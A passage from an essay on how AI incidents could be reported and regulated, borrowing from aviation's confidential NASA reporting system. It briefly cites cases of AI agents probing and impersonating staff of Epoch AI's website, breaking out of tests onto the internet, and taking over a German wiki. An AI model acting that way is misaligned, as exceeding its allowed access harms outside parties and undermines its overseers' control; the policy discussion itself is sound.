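Outsiders already discover many incidents. Hugging Face announced the intrusion into its servers, and independent researchers found the agents on the German wiki. In October 2026, agents in a test by Trajectory Labs probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI published its own account, *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, so disclosure did not depend on the agents' operator.

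Employees can also reveal what a company hides, as OpenAI's staff did when they spoke to Reuters about the wiki. California protects some employees who report safety risks, but New York's law does not. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year. Auditors who can see test records might find incidents that neither victims nor employees have noticed.

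The concealment objection applies much less to public chatbots. xAI could not have hidden millions of images that Grok had posted on X. A large fine for that kind of misbehavior would not push it into secrecy, though it might make a company less willing to keep internal records of the warnings it had received. Regulators can therefore punish public scandals more harshly than incidents that a company finds in its own tests.

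### What AI companies could borrow from aviation

Aviation has long dealt with the same problem. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes and near misses to a system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA removes identifying details before adding reports to a public database.

A pilot who breaks a rule can usually avoid a fine or a suspended license by filing a report within ten days, though the FAA can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and it doesn't apply if the FAA has found that the pilot broke another rule in the previous five years.

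A similar system for AI would remove most of the publicity value of reporting, because a report that doesn't name the company can't advertise its model. It could also protect engineers who report something their managers would rather keep quiet. NASA's role matters because pilots might be reluctant to confess to the agency that can ground them. An AI system would probably also need a neutral body between engineers and regulators.

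The comparison has limits. Pilots have a strong personal reason to make flying safer because they are on the plane, while an AI company may suffer little from harm to strangers. There are also thousands of pilots but only a few companies that train the most powerful models, so a report about hundreds of agents escaping a test would be easy to trace, even without a name. And business customers need names to avoid the worst companies.

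The exclusion for deliberate violations would also matter. Anthropic's first three break-ins might qualify for protection, because the company didn't know its tests could reach the internet and it reported what it found. X's image button probably wouldn't qualify, because the company kept it running for days after the abuse became obvious.

When a plane crashes, a separate agency investigates and publishes its findings, including the airline's name, instead of leaving the crash to confidential reports. A similar system for AI would mean a public investigation when an agent breaks into another company's systems, and a protected report when it tries to leave a test and fails. The German wiki would be a difficult case, because OpenAI's agents took over a real website but did little measurable damage.
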